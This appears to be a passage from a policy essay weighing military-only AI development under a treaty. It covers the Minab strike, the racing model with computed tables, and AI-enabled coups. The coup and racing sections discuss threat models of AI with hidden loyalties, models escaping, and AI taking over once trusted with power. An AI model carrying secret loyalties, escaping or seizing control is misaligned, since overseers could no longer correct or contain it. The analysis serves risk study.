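This suggests that a government restricting civilian AI may soon make exceptions for its own agencies. It is weak evidence about a treaty, because the order restricted access for less than three weeks and did not stop anyone from training models. The order also shows that a badly designed restriction can cut off a government's own users, which officials would try to avoid next time.

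### The Minab strike

Armed forces also have reasons to use AI before anyone has checked it properly. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the Maven system helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets. After a month the total was 13,000. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment warns in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have very little time to review each target and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

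One of the strikes on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*.

The causes of the strike are still in dispute. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision, though this is his opinion and not an investigation's finding. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance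 on Palantir's system. These explanations are compatible, because software can recommend a target from old data and a hurried officer can approve it.

The strike does not prove that AI makes armed forces more careless. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner without any AI, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such disasters often begin with assumptions nobody challenges. AI that copies existing procedures can make the same error faster. Lewis thinks the bigger question is whether anyone checks the results afterwards.

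The checking has been slow. An independent investigation began in March and interviewed service members, but the Pentagon had published no findings by late November. The military also delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Anthropic, by contrast, published its account of the June order the day the order arrived. That account served the company's interests, but outsiders could examine and dispute it.

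Armed forces learn from some mistakes. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The AI verification could help if the second system uses different data from the first, but their agreement is weak evidence if both rely on the same old map.

For the break-even calculation, Minab is modest evidence that military users deploy AI under pressure and resist outside scrutiny. It is much weaker evidence about loss of control, because Maven suggests targets for people to approve and nobody has reported that it pursued an aim of its own.

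### Testing discipline and security

The main reply is that armed forces can be unusually careful with dangerous technology. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy introduced a strict safety programme, SUBSAFE, and has not lost a submarine certified under it since. The Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI require staff to look for unintended consequences and build in ways of switching systems off, as Mishra and colleagues describe. Commercial developers' safety standards are also low. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security.

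SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, worked for a mature technology that engineers understood and changed slowly, whereas a military AI model may be obsolete within months. Nobody knows how to certify that a very capable model is safe, so even a disciplined military would mostly be following procedures that may not detect an unsafe one. Armed forces are most careful about accidents that destroy their own equipment. They may pay less attention to harm suffered by foreigners, or to a danger that senior officers don't believe in.

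Security is a better argument. A classified network with no internet connection makes it harder for thieves to steal a model and for the model to escape, as unreleased commercial models did in 2026. But a military model may be connected to intelligence databases, communications and eventually weapons, so it could more easily do serious damage without escaping. Armed forces also want some abilities that commercial safeguards are meant to block, especially for cyberattacks.

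### Seizing power with a military's AI

Military control would also put the most capable systems in the hands of a few officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that this could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Past coups needed many soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or warn others. Replacing these people with AI systems could remove this check.

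"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three main dangers. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could build in a secret loyalty that testers don't find. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI with unmatched abilities in areas such as planning, persuasion and cyberattack. A president might use such systems to remove the limits on presidential power, or a general might use them to overthrow the president.

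The earlier arithmetic for whistleblowers also applies to plots. If each participant has a 1% chance of reporting the plot (another invented figure), the chance that nobody reports it is less than 1% with 500 participants but about 82% with 20.

If only military AI progress continues, exclusive access to advanced AI becomes much more likely, since companies, courts and opposition parties would have only older models. The danger is greatest if armed forces take over the companies' chips and staff, and smallest if they keep only their present computing power. Possible safeguards include requiring military AI to obey the law, letting independent teams check it for hidden loyalties, and dividing control so that no small group commands most of the systems. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for about 15 years, which suggests that outsiders could struggle to confirm that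 a government had adopted any of these safeguards.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson and colleagues' report argues that someone attempting a coup would make it easier for AI to take over for itself, because they have to trust it with power and cannot easily use other people to supervise it. If that is right, the risks of a coup and of losing control of AI would often rise together. The commenter was disagreeing with the objection that a coup still needs AI that does what its owner wants, so people worried about loss of control should worry less about coups.

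### The racing model

A mathematical model can help judge how having fewer, more hostile developers would affect the risk. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

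In the model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ is how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, even its own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the teams' enmity. The cut also makes disaster slightly more likely if the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of d/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Doubling either the number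 of teams or their enmity halves the safety level, unless it was at the maximum.

If each team knows only its own ability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take greater risks. If everyone's ability is public, the best team wins and sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes large risks only when a rival is close behind.

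The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 1. The percentages are chances of disaster once somebody builds the AI. They show how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
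| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Two secret military programmes would probably know a fair amount about their own ability but little about each other's. Today's companies know more about their competitors because they can test one another's released models. Suppose a treaty replaced five fairly open companies (enmity 0.5) with two secret programmes (enmity 1). The chance of disaster would stay at 67%, because the greater enmity would cancel the benefit of having fewer teams.

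That result depends on μ. If ability matters twice as much (μ = 2), the same change lowers the chance of disaster from 45% to 33%. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, keeping abilities secret raises the risk from 42% to 56% when μ is 1, but lowers it from 23% to 19% when μ is 2. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. The treaty's inspectors should therefore not assume that hiding military progress makes a race safer.

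The model's results are more encouraging when one state continues while its rival verifiably stops, because a team with a large known lead has no reason to skimp on safety. But the leader has to believe that the rival has really stopped, and the model leaves out the possibility that the rival attacks the leader's data centres.

Other assumptions in the model also fit armed forces badly. Its teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are, whereas real leaders may badly underestimate the danger. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but a commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, objects that AI may need some safety to work well in the real world. A general who wants reliable weapons would agree, though a weapon that reliably hits its targets can still be dangerous in other ways. Finally, the model caps enmity at 1, while a government at war might prefer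 a shared disaster to an enemy's victory.

Finally, the model covers only the second half of the break-even calculation, because it estimates how carefully the winner behaves but not how soon anyone wins. Two poorly funded teams might take as many risks as five well-funded ones but need many more years to build anything dangerous.

### Misuse, war and loss of control

The answer may differ for each kind of catastrophe. The ratings below are judgements that compare each version with a world without a treaty.

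| What continues | Misuse by outsiders | Seizure of power | War | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces with their present computing | Lower | Slightly higher | About the same | Lower |
| Armed forces with commercial chips and staff | Lower | Much higher | Higher | Unclear |
| Companies under defence contracts | Slightly lower | Higher | Higher | About the same |
| One state's military only | Lower | Higher | Higher | Probably lower |

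The clearest argument for allowing only military AI progress is that it would limit misuse by criminals and terrorists. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the greatest threat is AI that helps individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction or divide societies. Keeping new models on classified networks would deny them that help unless someone stole the models. But it would not affect models that are already public, and it would leave governments freer to misuse AI against their own citizens.

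The risk of war looks worse, because a new data centre would no longer have an innocent civilian explanation. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI. If they think that AI will soon be able to disable their nuclear weapons, they may attack first, even if they are wrong. Sarah Kreps argues that long uncertainty before advanced AI arrives is more dangerous than its arrival, and that faster, more open progress might be safer. By that reasoning, slow and secret military progress would be close to the worst combination.

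Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger, so he would have more reason to welcome the delay. Fearon also doubts that AI will let any state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or defend itself perfectly against them. If leaders come to agree, nuclear deterrence should make an attack on a great power's AI project less likely. But neither side could easily show the other that its secret project didn't threaten the other's nuclear deterrent, and misjudgement is the main way a war over these projects could start.

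The risk of losing control of AI depends most on how much progress slows. Limiting armed forces to the computing power they have now would almost certainly reduce this risk for some years. If AI companies could continue their work under defence contracts, the risk would fall little, if at all, because the same researchers would be building similar systems with less outside scrutiny. Secrecy would also make it harder for independent safety researchers to study the most dangerous models, so they might learn less in the extra time.

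Splitting the earlier invented figures among the three kinds of catastrophe shows how a delay can make the risk look lower at first even if handling gets worse. Suppose the 20% chance of mishandling consists of 12 percentage points for loss of control, 4 for war and 4 for misuse. Suppose military control raises loss of control to 18 and war to 8, while misuse stays at 4 because outsiders commit less of it and officials more. The chance of mishandling is then 30%, and with a 50% chance of a dangerous system the total risk is 15%, below the original 18%. Over two periods, the total risk is 22.5%, compared with about 20% if every sector had carried on.
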